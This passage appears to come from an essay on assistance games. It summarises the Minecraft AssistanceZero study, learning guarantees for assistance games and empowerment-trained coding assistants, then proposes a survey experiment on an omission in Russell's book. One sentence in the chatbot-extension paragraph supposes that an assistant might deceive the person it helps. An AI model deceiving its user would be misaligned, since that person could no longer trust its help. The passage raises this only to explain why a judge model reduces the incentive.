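Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, used the block-building video game Minecraft to test whether assistance games could work on a larger scale. A person sees a blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can't see the blueprint and has to infer what to do from the person's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in the space, which is 11 blocks by 10 by 10, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than twenty possible goals. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

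A standard learning algorithm did badly because most of the assistant's early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. It separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and AssistanceZero uses these predictions to search through possible moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from about 200 to 158.

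The program also needed a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. They then compared several kinds of simulated builder with real people working alone.

| Builder | Share of the house finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, roughly noisily rational | 79% | 99% |
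| Simulated, planning for the highest score | 82% | 100% |
| Simulated, imitating the recorded players | 9% | 41% |
| Simulated, combining imitation with planning | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% |

The two models that assumed people were close to rational built much too fast, and assistants trained with them performed worst. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore chose the model that combined imitation with planning. Sixteen new participants needed significantly fewer actions with an assistant trained on this model than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant that imitated the expert's recorded actions. In one example, the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

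This experiment avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because the researchers gave the recorded players their goals. When a player misplaced a block, the researchers could identify the mistake from the blueprint. They could therefore learn how people turn a goal into behavior, which is impossible from behavior alone. Nobody has a similar record of what the man who eats cake wants, so nobody can train a model of his mistakes in the same way.

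Laidlaw and colleagues would like to apply the method to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a task described in words, the assistant would try to help without seeing the description, and another model would judge whether the assistant succeeded. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the person because the judge could see the real task. But the designers would still have to write the tasks. If someone furious with her boss asks for help with a resignation letter, the task might be to write the letter or to stop her from sending it that night.

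*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a more theoretical paper that Russell co-wrote, gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for assistance games played over many rounds. Over time, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies could have earned. Cutting any remaining shortfall from that level to a tenth of its size can take about 10,000 times as many rounds, or about 100 times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists think are different turn out to be the same.

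Their guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round. In the example of Harriet's coffee, Robbie would find out after each cup how good it had been for her, so he would not need to infer her preferences from her choices.

Researchers make similar assumptions elsewhere. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) begins with a person whose choices reflect her preferences plus random noise, and assumes that the machine knows how noisy her choices are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that assistance games are too hard to solve exactly in general, so they study a class of games in which a single action can reveal the person's goal, as in their block-building example.

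Some researchers are trying to avoid inferring rewards at all. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase people's ability to bring about the changes they want. Dragan, who helped invent cooperative IRL, is a co-author. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions. The approach works well for programmers, who usually benefit from more control, but it would be less help to a dieter, who might be better off with less access to tempting food.

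### An experiment that could measure the effect

Researchers could find out directly whether the omission matters by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of assistance games. Four versions would be enough:

- One describes the method and says nothing about irrationality.
- One adds that the machine needs a model of human error, as *Human Compatible* does.
- One also explains, using the cake eater, that watching people cannot supply that model.
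- One replaces that explanation with an equally long passage about a different problem, such as the computing power required.

Afterwards, participants would estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that a machine could learn what someone really wants if it could watch her forever, and rate how promising the approach is overall. The comparison between the second and third versions matters most, because it would show what readers of the book might have thought if Russell had included the missing point. The fourth version would test whether any bad news has the same effect. If answers typically vary by about 25 points from person to person, the researchers would need roughly 400 people per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

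Researchers could test other possible causes of the optimism at the same time. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would learn that a leading AI researcher had proposed the method. A second random draw would decide which half read about the off switch. If either addition raised people's ratings much more than including the omitted explanation lowered them, the omission would be at most a minor cause of optimism.

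People who read about the limit might become less confident that watching people is enough to learn their preferences, but still find assistance games just as promising. The omission would then have left readers misinformed without making them too optimistic. A few paragraphs may also have a stronger effect on their own than in a long book, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with Russell's whole chapter on human complications, adding one sentence about the limit to half the copies.
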